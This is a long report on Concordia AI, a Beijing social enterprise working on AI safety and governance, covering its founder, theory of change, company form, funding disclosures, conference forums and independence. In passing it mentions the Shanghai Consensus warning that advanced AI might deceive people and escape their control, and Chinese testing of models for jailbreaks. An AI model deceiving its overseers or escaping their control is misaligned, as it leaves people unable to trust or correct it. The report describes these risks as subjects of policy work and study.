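# Concordia AI: its social enterprise model, theory of change and funding

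## What Concordia AI is and what it says it is trying to achieve

Concordia AI (安远AI) is a social enterprise in Beijing that works on the safety and governance of artificial intelligence. Brian Tse founded it and is its chief executive. A social enterprise pursues a social purpose and earns at least part of its income by selling services. In China, the term usually describes a status that a certifier awards, not a legal form. Concordia AI advises Chinese policymakers and companies, holds forums at large AI conferences and publishes research in English about AI safety in China.

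Most of this work concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Frontier AI risk means severe harm from such models, either because someone misuses them (for a cyberattack or to make a biological weapon, for example) or because people lose control of them. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), by Jason Zhou, Kwan Yee Ng and Tse of Concordia AI, also includes narrower systems with dangerous uses, such as models for bioengineering, and excludes autonomous weapons. It notes for English readers that the Chinese phrase 人工智能安全 covers both AI safety and AI security, which is about protecting AI systems from attack. Several Chinese industry associations had projects on the subject by 2024, mainly on content and data security. So a Chinese announcement about AI 安全 may have little to do with frontier AI risk.

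### The founder and the name

Tse was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before moving into AI safety, according to SCAI's *Brian TSE* (2025), a contributor's biography from a conference on AI in Singapore. In *Chinese AI*, an autumn 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Tse said he had started in AI about ten years earlier, at Tsinghua University and a start-up that made deep-learning hardware. He then went to Britain as a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that began at Oxford. He was also a senior adviser to the Partnership on AI, which brings together companies and non-profits, and around 2019 he advised OpenAI on the social effects of early language models such as GPT-2 and on how to release them. He also wrote the Chinese version of the OpenAI Charter, the company's statement of principles, according to GovAI's *Brian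 Tse*. Back in Beijing, he worked with the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, on one of the first sets of AI ethics principles from a Chinese institution.

Tse told the podcast that he founded Concordia AI "around that time", but gave no year. It must have been between about 2019 and 2022, because in 2022 Ng wrote as one of the organisation's research analysts in a forum thread, *Does China have AI alignment resources/institutions*.

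The organisation was then called Concordia Consulting. Another participant in the same thread gives its Chinese name as 安远咨询, in which the last two characters mean "consulting". By its first newsletter, *AI Safety in China #1* (2023), it had kept 安远 and replaced "consulting" with "AI". The newsletter does not comment on the old name. In October 2023, the forum post *New report on the state of AI safety in China* still credited the work to Concordia Consulting, and GovAI's page on Tse still uses that name. The organisation continued consulting after the name change, and in 2024 it disclosed fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore.

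### The argument of 2018

Some years earlier, Tse had argued in print for roughly this kind of work. Todd and Tse wrote *Improving Sino-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks and other key problems* for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice group from the effective altruism movement, whose members use evidence and reason to look for the most effective ways to do good. Global catastrophic risks are dangers on the scale of an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war or an AI system beyond human control. 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance* dates the piece to 2018.

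80,000 Hours' *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks* is a revised version that makes the same argument. China is a nuclear power, has nearly a fifth of the world's people and is probably the third most important country in shaping advanced AI, after the United States and Britain. Nobody can therefore deal with these risks well without China. Yet Western groups that work on them know little about the country and have few contacts among its experts. They lack knowledge more than money. According to the guide, the work needs ten or more people who have each spent at least three years studying the relevant subjects or living in China.

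The guide's more distinctive advice is that such people should avoid mass outreach and instead build a small number of strong ties with Chinese experts. A first message is hard to take back, and a group that the Chinese government blacklists may never recover. Translation had also been a problem. The first Chinese term for "effective altruism" implied great self-sacrifice and sounded like a foreign political ideology, and one possible term for "existential risk" was very close to the title of a computer game. The guide also notes that no Chinese organisation worked explicitly on long-term AI safety, so anyone who cared about the subject would have to encourage it inside Chinese companies and laboratories.

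That comes close to describing the gap Concordia AI came to fill, though the link is an inference from the shared author and ideas. The guide also draws on several weeks of research by an unnamed expert, very probably Tse, who had studied at Tsinghua and the University of Hong Kong and worked for J.P. Morgan in Hong Kong and an AI start-up in Beijing. The guide was mainly about helping Westerners understand China and work with it, whereas Concordia AI also tries to change what Chinese companies and regulators do.

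### The theory of change

A theory of change is the chain of steps by which an organisation expects its activities to produce the result it wants. Concordia AI tends to list its aims and activities, so the order of the steps below and the links between them are this report's reconstruction.

1. Chinese researchers, companies and officials learn of frontier AI risk. Concordia AI has stated the activities, among them lectures, translations and support for safety researchers. That they should lead on to changes in practice is reconstructed. The assumption is that these people are receptive and mainly lack information.
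2. They adopt safety practices and rules. Concordia AI states this aim: Tse spoke in 2025 of helping AI companies to develop safety frameworks and of sitting on national standards committees. The assumption is that companies will accept the cost while they compete with one another, and will do what they have put on paper.
3. People abroad get accurate information about China. Concordia AI states this outright, and its report of October 2023 set out to close a "knowledge gap". The assumption is that foreign distrust comes largely from ignorance, and that foreigners will believe an organisation based in Beijing.
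4. Shared standards and agreements between China and other countries become possible. International cooperation is a stated aim; its dependence on the other three steps is reconstructed. The assumption is that rival governments will act on what experts agree.

Concordia AI works inside China and abroad at the same time, and agreements need both kinds of work. Each can also damage the other. If Chinese companies do not change their practices, accurate information about China will not reassure anyone.

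The assumption about a receptive audience has the best support of the four. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. In 2022 Ng could point to an article on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people in all areas, by Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, two scientists who advised the government on AI strategy. But the same history makes it harder to credit Concordia AI with the spread of concern. Concordia AI wrote in its 2023 report that GPT-3, released in 2020, prompted more academics to discuss the subject, and Ng said in the Carnegie Council podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) that discussion grew rapidly after ChatGPT.

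Adoption looks weaker. The 2023 report called Chinese laboratories' governance of their own frontier risks largely "passive" and found that the tests they disclosed were mostly for truthfulness and toxic content, and seldom for dangerous capabilities. Two years later, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that no Chinese signatory of the Seoul commitments, a set of voluntary safety pledges from 2024, had fulfilled them. Compliance elsewhere was also uneven. There has been some progress since. In autumn 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, covered a new safety department at ByteDance, a staged release of the model GLM-5.3 and a warning from China's AI regulator about loss of control. None of this shows that Concordia AI caused these developments.

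Concordia AI's information work aims to counter the belief that China does not care about AI safety and that other countries would be foolish to hold back. *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S*, Tse's opinion piece for Time, attacked that reasoning as flawed and as cover for a "reckless race to the bottom". The host of the podcast had recently heard people from leading American developers take the belief for granted. After speaking to Tse, he concluded that the burden of proof lay on anyone who used China as a reason to be reckless. This is the effect the work is meant to have, but he was one sympathetic listener, and he said he had never been to China. A sceptic could accept every fact in Concordia AI's reports and still doubt that worried scientists would restrain the Chinese state in a contest with the United States. Concordia AI itself wrote in its first newsletter that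 the willingness of the Chinese government, or any other, to act on extreme risks "remains to be seen".

Much of the preparation for agreements between countries takes place in unofficial talks, which diplomats call Track 1.5 when some officials take part and Track 2 when none do. The spring 2024 report counted eight such dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022, only two of them chiefly about frontier AI safety. In May 2026 the Chinese and American governments opened an official dialogue on AI. This is the kind of result the theory of change predicts, but the two governments might have acted for reasons unrelated to the unofficial talks.

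### How the self-description has changed

Concordia AI has described itself in different words over the years. The table shows four versions, taken from Ng's forum comment, the first newsletter, the closing pages of the spring 2024 report and Tse's podcast interview. Field-building, a term used in the 2024 version, means bringing people into a research area through lectures, fellowships, translations and conferences. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend.

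| When | Overall aim | Areas of work |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Safe and responsible AI, with a focus on China | No list; the examples are a lecture series on alignment and translations |
| 2023 | None beyond a focus on AI safety and governance | Expert advice; support for AI safety communities in China; international cooperation |
| Spring 2024 | AI that is safe and in line with global interests | Advice on safety and governance in China; technical field-building in China; international cooperation |
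| Autumn 2025 | Advancing AI safety and governance globally | Standards and policy; work with AI companies; global dialogue |

International cooperation appears in all three lists, but field-building became less prominent. Field-building supplied all the examples in 2022, was one of three areas in 2023 and 2024, and was no longer listed by autumn 2025. By then, work with companies had become a separate area, though earlier it could only have come under "advice". The geographic focus has also widened. In 2025 Tse spoke of an "Asian perspective" and of forums in both China and Singapore. A job advert from about November 2024, Concordia AI's *Research Manager/Researcher, International AI Governance*, was for a post in Singapore that included work on Southeast Asian views of AI governance.

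The change may be smaller than it looks in the table. Tse was answering an interviewer's question and said the work was "roughly" in three parts. The forums he listed under global dialogue bring academics together, which is a form of field-building. Work with industry was not new either. By spring 2024 Concordia AI was already consulting for companies and held a post as deputy chief expert on the safety governance committee of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China (AIIA), an industry association.

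No newer mission statement has come to light, so the best guide to Concordia AI's aims in 2026 is what it has produced. Its newsletter for the year lists regular policy briefs, a new edition of the State of AI Safety in China report, a platform that tracks the risks of frontier models, and a July forum at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), held each year in Shanghai. The newsletter's site also has a separate heading for "Safety Evals". In late 2025 Concordia AI advertised a post in Beijing, *Researcher, AI x Biosecurity*, for someone to work out how AI might contribute to biological threats and how to reduce the danger. These activities fit the 2025 description better than the 2024 one, with testing and analysis of particular risks more prominent than before.

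Concordia AI does not appear to have explained why field-building is no longer on the list. Tse told the podcast that the mission had been clear "since our day one", which suggests that he does not think it has changed. The 2024 report refers readers to an annual review for 2023, but that review predates the change and so cannot explain it.

One possible reason is that the research field had grown to the point where it needed Concordia AI less, while the companies building the models had done much less about frontier risk and offered more to gain. Concordia AI's October 2023 report found at least thirteen Chinese laboratories publishing on AI safety. Its spring 2024 report counted nearly 15 papers a month on frontier AI safety, up from 6 a month in the seven months before, and in 2025 Tse spoke of about 31 groups with several papers each. The definitions changed between counts, so the totals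 of groups do not show a trend, but the figures still make this explanation more likely than the failure of field-building. *AI Safety in China: Part 2*, a pseudonymous forum post of May 2023, argued that AI safety was almost non-existent in China, with perhaps 10 to 20 people in jobs, most of them expatriates from the effective altruism movement whose field-building had not worked. That was an outsider's guess and is hard to reconcile with Concordia AI's figures, although the two were counting different things.

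## Company form, income and governance

In *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI called itself a "certified social enterprise" and the only social enterprise in China focused on AI safety and governance. It did not name the certifier. Chinese national law has no equivalent of Britain's community interest company, a legal form that limits how much profit the owners may take, so social enterprise status depends on a certificate.

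China has several certification schemes for social enterprises. The best-known national one began at the China Charity Fair in Shenzhen in 2015. Beijing has had its own since 2018, run by an association of social enterprises, and Chengdu's city government started another that same year. The criteria differ, but assessors generally look for a registered organisation that puts its social purpose before profit, earns money and has some evidence of social results. Both companies and non-profits can apply. An organisation in Beijing could have applied to the national scheme or the city's.

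The certificate therefore does not show Concordia AI's legal form. It is probably an ordinary limited company. It began as Concordia Consulting and earns consulting fees, and the Bush China Foundation, an American group that works on relations with China, calls it a "Beijing-based startup" in a biography of Tse. This evidence is not conclusive, because Chinese non-profits may also charge for services.

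### Why it might have chosen to be a company

Concordia AI does not seem to have said publicly why it is not a non-profit. Chinese law offers some likely reasons.

The usual form for a non-profit that provides services is a "social service organisation", which the 1998 regulations call a private non-enterprise unit. The civil affairs authorities will normally register one only if it has a sponsor, which is a government department or government-authorised body that agrees to supervise its work. Since 2013 some groups, including scientific and technological ones, have in principle been able to register without a sponsor, but local officials apply the exemption unevenly. A company needs no sponsor, and can hire staff and send invoices once it has registered with the market regulator.

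A small group with an unfamiliar subject would probably have struggled to find an official sponsor. Around 2020, few Chinese government departments would have seen the long-term safety of AI as part of their work, and an official who agreed to sponsor such a group would have been responsible for whatever it did. A sponsor would also have had a formal say in the work of an organisation that wanted to present itself abroad as independent.

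Foreign money falls under a separate statute, the Law on the Administration of Activities of Overseas NGOs, in force since January 2017. It applies to foundations, think tanks and other non-profits from outside the mainland, including those from Hong Kong. These groups must either register an office with the police, which requires a Chinese sponsor, or file each temporary activity together with a Chinese partner. If they do neither, they may not fund anyone on the mainland to carry out activities, and no person or organisation there may accept their money.

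That ban also applies to companies. Unlike a registered non-profit, a company cannot be the Chinese partner for a temporary activity, because the partner must be a state body, a mass organisation, a public institution or a registered non-profit. But a company can sell its services to foreign businesses, which the law does not cover. It is less clear whether it can do paid work for a foreign non-profit, because the ban covers commissioning activities as well as funding them.

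The need for a sponsor is a good explanation for the company form. The rules on foreign money are a better explanation for why the income Concordia AI has disclosed consists of fees. It is also possible that Tse, who came from banking, started a consultancy and never had a strong reason to convert it.

The company form makes it harder for outsiders to learn how the organisation works. A registered charity in China must publish an annual report and financial accounts. A company files an annual report on a public register, with details of its shareholders and their capital, but may keep its revenue and profit private. Its owners may also take profits out, unless its articles or the terms of its certificate prevent this. A company also needs customers, and Concordia AI's may belong to the industry whose safety it studies.

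### What it has disclosed about its income

The first statement about funding in Concordia AI's English newsletter appeared in the opening issue of 2023. Concordia AI described itself as independent and "not affiliated to or funded by any government or political groups", but did not mention clients.

The spring 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China* repeated the statement almost word for word under the heading "Conflicts of interest". It added that Concordia AI had "received consulting fees from various companies in mainland China, Hong Kong, and Singapore". It then said, "No financial engagement with these companies was related to this report's creation." Concordia AI said it believed its findings were objective and was disclosing the potential conflict for transparency.

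Concordia AI probably made the addition because it decided that readers of a long report on Chinese companies should know that some companies paid it. The addition does not mean that the fees began between the two statements, since the organisation had been called Concordia Consulting and was presumably already doing consulting work.

That was an improvement, but it leaves out most of what a reader would need to judge the conflict. Concordia AI named no clients and gave no amounts, dates or share of total income. The wording could cover anything from a single workshop for a bank in Hong Kong to a long contract with a leading Chinese AI developer. The clients might also include state-owned companies, since many people would not count a fee from one as government funding.

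Tse said on The Cognitive Revolution in 2025 that Concordia AI provided "expert consultations to government bodies". The 2024 statement probably means that these consultations are unpaid, but Concordia AI has not said so directly.

The statement also does not rule out philanthropy, since a foundation or a rich individual is neither a government nor a political group. The passage about fees is a disclosure of one conflict of interest, not a full list of Concordia AI's sources of income. It does not establish that fees cover all the costs or that hidden donors cover the rest.

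Those costs are probably not trivial. The advert from late 2025 for a biosecurity researcher in Beijing offered US$76,000 to US$108,000 a year, according to a machine-written summary on an effective altruism job board. Five salaries in that range would total $380,000 to $540,000 a year, before rent, travel or conferences. Concordia AI also listed consulting among the team's activities in that advert, so it had not stopped consulting.

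The wording above dates from 2024. Concordia AI has since released a 2025 edition of the report and, on 14 July 2026, a 2026 edition. These are the first places to check for a fuller or changed disclosure.

### The search for grants

Philanthropists concerned about catastrophic risk have funded much of the AI safety work outside China, and several of them publish their grants. The most useful list comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which assesses applications and advises donors, chiefly Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, on which grants to make. The list covers rounds from 2019 to 2026 and includes no grant to Concordia AI, Concordia Consulting or Brian Tse.

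The same list includes large grants to organisations that do related work. The Oxford China Policy Lab studies China and technology policy, and the Singapore AI Safety Hub supports AI safety work in Singapore, where Concordia AI has also been expanding. The table gives the recommended grants, with matching pledges in brackets. A matching pledge is paid only if the organisation raises money elsewhere.

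| Round | Oxford China Policy Lab | Singapore AI Safety Hub |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, second half | $10,000 | None |
| 2023, second half | $253,000 | None |
| 2024 | $219,000 | None |
| 2025 | $480,000 (+$239,000) | $300,000 (+$36,000) |
| 2026 | $1,395,000 (+$206,000) | $474,000 (+$496,000) |

The Oxford group's grants come to about $2.4 million before matching. Most of its 2026 money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who joined Tallinn as a donor in that round. In 2024 Tallinn also gave $500,000 to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western scientists. These donors fund work on China, so a lack of interest in the subject cannot explain why Concordia AI is missing.

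The law might explain why Concordia AI has no publicly disclosed grant from an American donor. The Oxford China Policy Lab receives its grants through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an American charity, and the Singapore hub's 2026 grant goes to a company in Singapore. Neither arrangement requires a payment to an organisation on the Chinese mainland. It is also possible that Concordia AI never applied, that it applied and failed, or that it judged the money not worth the damage such a grant would do to its standing in Beijing.

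Web searches under the same three names turn up no grants from EA Funds, a group of funds linked to effective altruism, or from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), one of the largest funders of AI safety. This is weaker evidence than a complete list of grants would be, because search engines do not index every entry in a grant database.

Even a complete list of grants can leave out some funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has recommended grants to other grantmakers, including the Long-Term Future Fund, but its list doesn't show where they sent the money. The Long-Term Future Fund referred two grants worth $120,000 to private funders in a single round, according to EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), and private donors don't have to publish anything. The fund has since closed, and EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* directs applicants to a successor, the Transformative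 AI Fund, so tracing the money now means checking both funds.

An organisation in Beijing also has more reason than most to keep a foreign donor's name private. Concordia AI's absence from these lists could mean either that it took no grants or that it took them without publicity. The only firm finding is that the Survival and Flourishing Fund has not named it as a recipient in its rounds.

### Who controls it and where its staff sit

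Concordia AI's English descriptions of itself do not name its shareholders, a board of directors or a standing group of advisers. The spring 2024 report thanks "affiliates and collaborators" and expert reviewers without naming them, but commenting on a draft does not give anyone power over the organisation.

If Concordia AI is a company, the Chinese company register should list its shareholders and senior officers. Anyone with its exact registered name could look them up, but its English publications use only its trading name. GovAI, by comparison, lists its US tax status and tax number at the foot of its website, along with its British subsidiary's registration number.

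It is also unclear whether Concordia AI has a legal entity in Singapore. In the advert of about November 2024, it wrote of a "growing presence" there and of working with the AI Verify Foundation, which the Singapore government set up to promote AI testing, but it did not name a Singapore company or charity as the employer. This matters for its funding because a Singapore entity could accept foreign grants for work outside mainland China without coming under the Chinese law on overseas NGOs. That possibility is not evidence that Concordia AI has such an entity or uses one in this way.

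Much more is public about the posts that Concordia AI and its staff hold elsewhere.

| Holder | Post | Host |
|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI | Deputy chief expert, AI safety governance committee | AIIA, the Chinese industry association |
| Concordia AI | Participant in national standards committees | China's official standards system |
| Brian Tse | Policy affiliate | GovAI |
| Kwan Yee Ng | Research affiliate | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative |
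| Kwan Yee Ng | Writer and contributor | International AI Safety Report |

Concordia AI reported the AIIA post in 2024 but did not say which staff member held it. Tse mentioned the standards committees in 2025 but did not name them. They may include groups under TC260, a committee in China's official standards body. *AI Safety in China #26*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, lists the leaders of a new standards group on AI safety. The chair is Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Lab, and the vice-chairs come from state bodies, including a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Concordia AI is not among the leaders but could be an ordinary member.

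Ng has the most prominent international role. Oxford AIGI's *Kwan Yee Ng* describes her as a senior programme manager at Concordia AI who handles its dealings with the United Nations, the global AI summits and Track 2 dialogues. It also lists her as a writer for the international scientific report on advanced AI, which is supported by 30 countries, the United Nations and the European Union. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) again lists her as a contributor affiliated with Concordia AI. Earlier, she was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and worked at Peking University with the international relations scholar Wang Jisi.

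These posts are evidence that specialists on both sides take Concordia AI's people seriously. They do not provide oversight, because GovAI and the Oxford initiative can end an affiliation but have no known authority over Concordia AI's budget or decisions.

### How independent it can be

An organisation with clients may go easy on companies that pay it or might pay it later. Concordia AI says that no payment was connected with the 2024 report. This addresses the concern that a company bought a favourable passage, but a consultant who hopes for another contract next year has a reason to be tactful even if nobody paid for the report. The problem is more serious when Concordia AI rates individual companies' models.

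There is some evidence against the suspicion. In an October 2023 report, Concordia AI criticised Chinese laboratories' handling of frontier risk, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted to flatter them. It also publishes databases of the policy documents and research papers behind its reports, so readers can check much of what it includes. Bias would be easier to hide in what it leaves out, or in how gently it treats a particular company. Without a client list, outsiders can't check whether such omissions or gentle treatment favour its clients.

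Independence from the state is harder to judge, because money is only one source of pressure. Concordia AI's influence in China depends on invitations to advise officials and join committees, which it could lose even if it kept all its clients. It also worked on a framework for managing frontier risk with the Shanghai AI Lab, which *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls "government-backed" and AI Frontiers calls state-backed. Even if Concordia AI takes no money from any government, as it says, it could still have good reasons to avoid embarrassing one.

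Concordia AI's writing keeps some distance from the Chinese government. Its first newsletter described part of a Chinese ambassador's speech at the United Nations as a "common Chinese government criticism of the US", without endorsing it, and pointed out that China's new rules on generative AI did not address extreme risks. These remarks are mild, and a Chinese academic could also make them. The spring 2024 report left out autonomous weapons. That was reasonable for a study of civilian AI, but it also let a Beijing company avoid one of the subjects it would be least free to write about.

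Foreign readers tend to worry about Beijing's influence on Concordia AI, while a Chinese official could worry about foreign influence. Tse's ideas come partly from effective altruism, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists GovAI and the Oxford initiative as recipients of Tallinn's money. Concordia AI has to look independent to both audiences, which may be one reason it says so little about its income. It could still publish the shares of its income that come from its largest client and from AI developers without naming anyone.

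## Raising awareness in China and explaining China abroad

In February 2022 Ng told a conference that many Chinese AI safety researchers studied robustness (keeping a system reliable when someone attacks it) or interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), but fewer studied alignment (giving a system the right goals). Concordia AI's earliest known programme, a lecture series on alignment that finished around that time, tried to fill that gap. In *Does China have AI alignment resources/institutions*, Ng called it the first such series in China. The speakers were Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah, Jacob Steinhardt, David Krueger, Max Tegmark and Brian Christian, all based in the West. Concordia AI translated some English texts on alignment to advertise the series. Ng did not say how many people attended.

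By spring 2024 the research had moved in the direction Concordia AI wanted. Among the Chinese papers on frontier safety that Concordia AI counted for *The State of AI Safety in China*, alignment was the most common subject and interpretability was rare. The lectures may have helped a few researchers get started, but ChatGPT came out between the lectures and the count, which gave companies with their own chatbots a commercial reason to study alignment. The count also leaves out papers on smaller models, where much of the interpretability work happens. Concordia AI was also not the only translator, since Stuart Russell's book on alignment, *Human Compatible*, already had a Chinese edition, which Huang Tiejun endorsed.

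The AI Safety and Alignment Fellowship should be a better test of field-building, because anyone with a list of fellows could check what they did afterwards. No information on its dates, class sizes or fellows' later careers has been found.

### The conference forums

Concordia AI then turned to China's big AI conferences. In an October 2023 report, it named WAIC and the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of AI as the two most important. Neither included a dedicated discussion of frontier risk in 2020. The Beijing conference had a forum on the subject in 2023, and Concordia AI has held one at WAIC every year since 2024.

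The first WAIC forum, on 5 July 2024, covered safety research, testing, policy and international cooperation. The speakers included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science; Gao Wen; and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University scholar who advises the Chinese government (Concordia AI, 2024). A deputy secretary-general of the Shanghai government opened the forum and promised support for safety researchers. Concordia AI's staff chaired every discussion, so it could bring together people who might not otherwise have met. One panel included Wei Kai of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank that tests models, and Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. Meserole asked for a "shared vocabulary" so that testing terms would mean the same thing everywhere.

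Many of the Chinese speakers already took the risks of AI seriously. Gao, for example, had co-written an article on the risks of AGI three years earlier. A forum might instead change the minds of the officials and engineers in the audience, but Concordia AI has published no figures on them. It posted recordings of the talks on YouTube, but China blocks the site, so they mainly serve viewers abroad.

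The forum has also had more competition. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance at WAIC that year, including its own, up from 15 the year before. A different organisation ran the first plenary session on safety, also in 2025. In 2026 Concordia AI's speakers included Bengio, Xue and Alondra Nelson, and they discussed open-weight models (which anyone can download and alter) and AI systems that improve themselves. But that year's main event was Xi Jinping's keynote, which DigiChina's *Forum* described as further proof of the government's attention to AI. Concordia AI now has a place at a conference that the Chinese leadership takes very seriously, though it is unlikely to be the reason they do.

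### The newsletter, the reports and the summits

Concordia AI's work for foreign readers is better documented than its work in China. It had published 31 regular issues of its English newsletter by 29 October 2026. It aimed for one a month, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) apologised for a delay caused partly by the Paris AI summit. By autumn 2026 an issue came out every two or three weeks. The sign-up notice beside the 2025 issue gave "over 1,000 subscribers". That is a small readership, but such a newsletter can have an effect if a few dozen of its readers advise governments or work at AI companies.

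The State of AI Safety in China reports are longer and come out less often. The first, of about 160 pages, came out in October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where Tse gave it to other guests. Concordia AI also briefed more than a dozen organisations on it, including Google DeepMind, the Brookings Institution and the Tony Blair Institute. Politico and the Chinese magazine Sixth Tone covered it. The second came out on 14 May 2024, the same month as the next summit, in Seoul. Concordia AI released the 2025 edition at WAIC and the 2026 edition, with an interactive website, three days before WAIC began. The release dates therefore no longer follow those of the Western-led summits.

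In 2025 Concordia AI also published *The State of AI Safety in Singapore*, presumably to do for Singapore what it had done for China. It called the report the first comprehensive analysis of the field there.

Concordia AI was one of ten academic and civil society organisations invited to the Seoul summit, where Tse addressed the ministers' session. In the speech, which Concordia AI published, Tse asked governments to agree on "red lines", meaning risks that no country should accept, to test models everywhere for signs that they were getting close to one, and to decide in advance what to do if a model crossed it. As an example of such testing, Tse told the ministers that in China a government think tank and two state-funded laboratories were already testing models for cybersecurity risks and for jailbreaks, which are tricks that get around a model's safeguards. This illustrates the third step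 of the theory of change, because it would have corrected a foreign official who thought nobody in China tested models.

In July 2025 Tse signed the Shanghai Consensus, a statement by Chinese and Western scientists that advanced AI might deceive people and escape their control. That same month Concordia AI and five partners, including the Carnegie Endowment, held a private workshop on how countries could warn each other of an AI crisis. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists Tse on a steering committee of 14, with Bengio and Xue. All this is good evidence of access. No evidence has come to light that a government changed a decision because of something Concordia AI told it, though such evidence would be much harder to find.

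### Who deserves the credit

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) is the best study of how concern about frontier risk gained an official foothold in China. It draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents to explain the origins of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities and state-backed institutes that launched in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. The association ran the 2025 plenary at WAIC.

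Singer and colleagues give most of the credit to a few well-connected people: Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner; and Xue Lan. They met foreign scientists, signed joint statements on extreme risk and watched Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes at the time of the Bletchley summit. They then wanted one for China. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea after Max Tegmark, who had spoken in Concordia AI's old lecture series, raised it. The government probably supported it more because it wanted a seat in international talks than because it feared catastrophe.

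The study mentions Concordia AI once, as Ng's employer, and describes it as an organisation that "began convening safety discussions in China". Carnegie knew Concordia AI well, since Carnegie's president and one of its fellows had spoken at the 2024 forum, so ignorance doesn't explain the brief mention. A history of who founded an association naturally concentrates on the founders and could easily overlook those who organised the meetings.

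The larger difficulty in judging Concordia AI's influence is that the same people attended all these meetings. Xue and Zeng Yi, a scientist who also helped to build the association, spoke at Concordia AI's forum in July 2024, a few weeks after the Beijing panel. But Zeng had already warned the UN Security Council about AI in 2023. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, another speaker at the forum, had joined Bengio and Russell in starting the International Dialogues on AI Safety in October 2023. Concordia AI did not run the latest of these dialogues either. According to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), the Safe AI Forum and an Oxford institute organised it. Any of these meetings might have mattered, and so might ChatGPT. The association would very probably exist without Concordia AI. Concordia AI may have made the contacts easier and the foreign arguments more familiar, which would be a real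 contribution, but nobody has measured it.

The study supports Concordia AI's general approach. It concludes that ideas about AI safety spread best when institutions inside a country adopt them for their own reasons, and a Beijing organisation is better placed to help with that than a foreign one. It also shows that much work remains, since the association appeared to have no budget or staff of its own when the study came out and did not test models.

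### The pessimists of 2023

Two 2023 posts on the forum LessWrong predicted that this kind of work would fail. *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* dismissed a Chinese AI guideline that encouraged some Western readers as "a PR statement" that nobody in China was discussing. The sequel, *AI Safety in China: Part 2*, argued that effective altruism was a "toxic brand" there because the Chinese distrust altruism itself. One participant in the discussion suggested hiring graduates in Shanghai to do technical work, since well-paid jobs would earn the field more respect than speeches.

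Someone replying to the first post disagreed, arguing that most senior Chinese leaders trained as engineers, so emotional appeals from Western intellectuals would fail but a technical case for safety might succeed.

The reply has proved more accurate than the posts. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of laboratories, institutes and standards bodies that work on testing advanced models. Triolo quotes a leading safety researcher who joked that Xi's remarks on the subject "could have been written by me". The posts' author expected too little, but may have been right about altruism, since none of the programmes described here appealed to it. People in the Chinese field have expanded it by talking about engineering, standards and national security, and speakers at Concordia AI's forums use the same language.

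Graylin, who attended the same conference, was less impressed. Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as obeying the rules, and loss of control is "largely absent" from their priorities. Graylin thinks foreign proposals have a better chance if they deal with criminals and terrorists who might use AI for cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. If that is right, Concordia AI has found an audience much more receptive to concerns about misuse than about loss of control.

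### Whether the picture is too kind

Concordia AI wants China and the West to cooperate, and cooperation is easier to argue for if China looks responsible. A reader could therefore reasonably suspect Concordia of leaving out unfavorable information about China.

On frontier risk, the suspicion is mostly wrong. The newsletter regularly plays down announcements that a publicist would promote. When WAIC issued a global action plan in 2025, Concordia AI wrote that its practical effect was uncertain because the central government had not issued it directly. It also noted that a new version of Chinese companies' voluntary safety commitments had dropped its references to particular frontier technologies, and that the companies' disclosures about their practices were "relatively generic". *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low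 priority, and that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. In *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk, Ng said that regulators had concentrated on social stability and data security, and that a document that named long-term risks such as self-replication had no concrete tests for them. These findings are close to what Graylin heard independently in 2026.

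The reports sometimes interpret the facts optimistically. The spring 2024 edition found that 8 of the 11 main safety research groups had a leading scientist with a major research honour, and concluded that their future safety work was likely to be good. Yet those honours were for past work, often on other subjects, and the report called the measures "incomplete and lagging". It also described a "growing convergence" between the major powers' views on AI safety.

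China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) makes a more serious criticism of that last claim. It argues that Westerners who see convergence have misunderstood what the Chinese government means by "safety". It examined standards from China's internet regulator that require developers to test a chatbot with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, of which violations of "core socialist values" come first. Sample questions that one of the drafting bodies helped to write treat the preservation of Uyghur culture as a threat to national unity. Ten of the 17 companies that had signed the voluntary safety commitments contributed to these standards. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites newer research that similarly found that political requirements are increasingly part of China's technical standards for generative AI.

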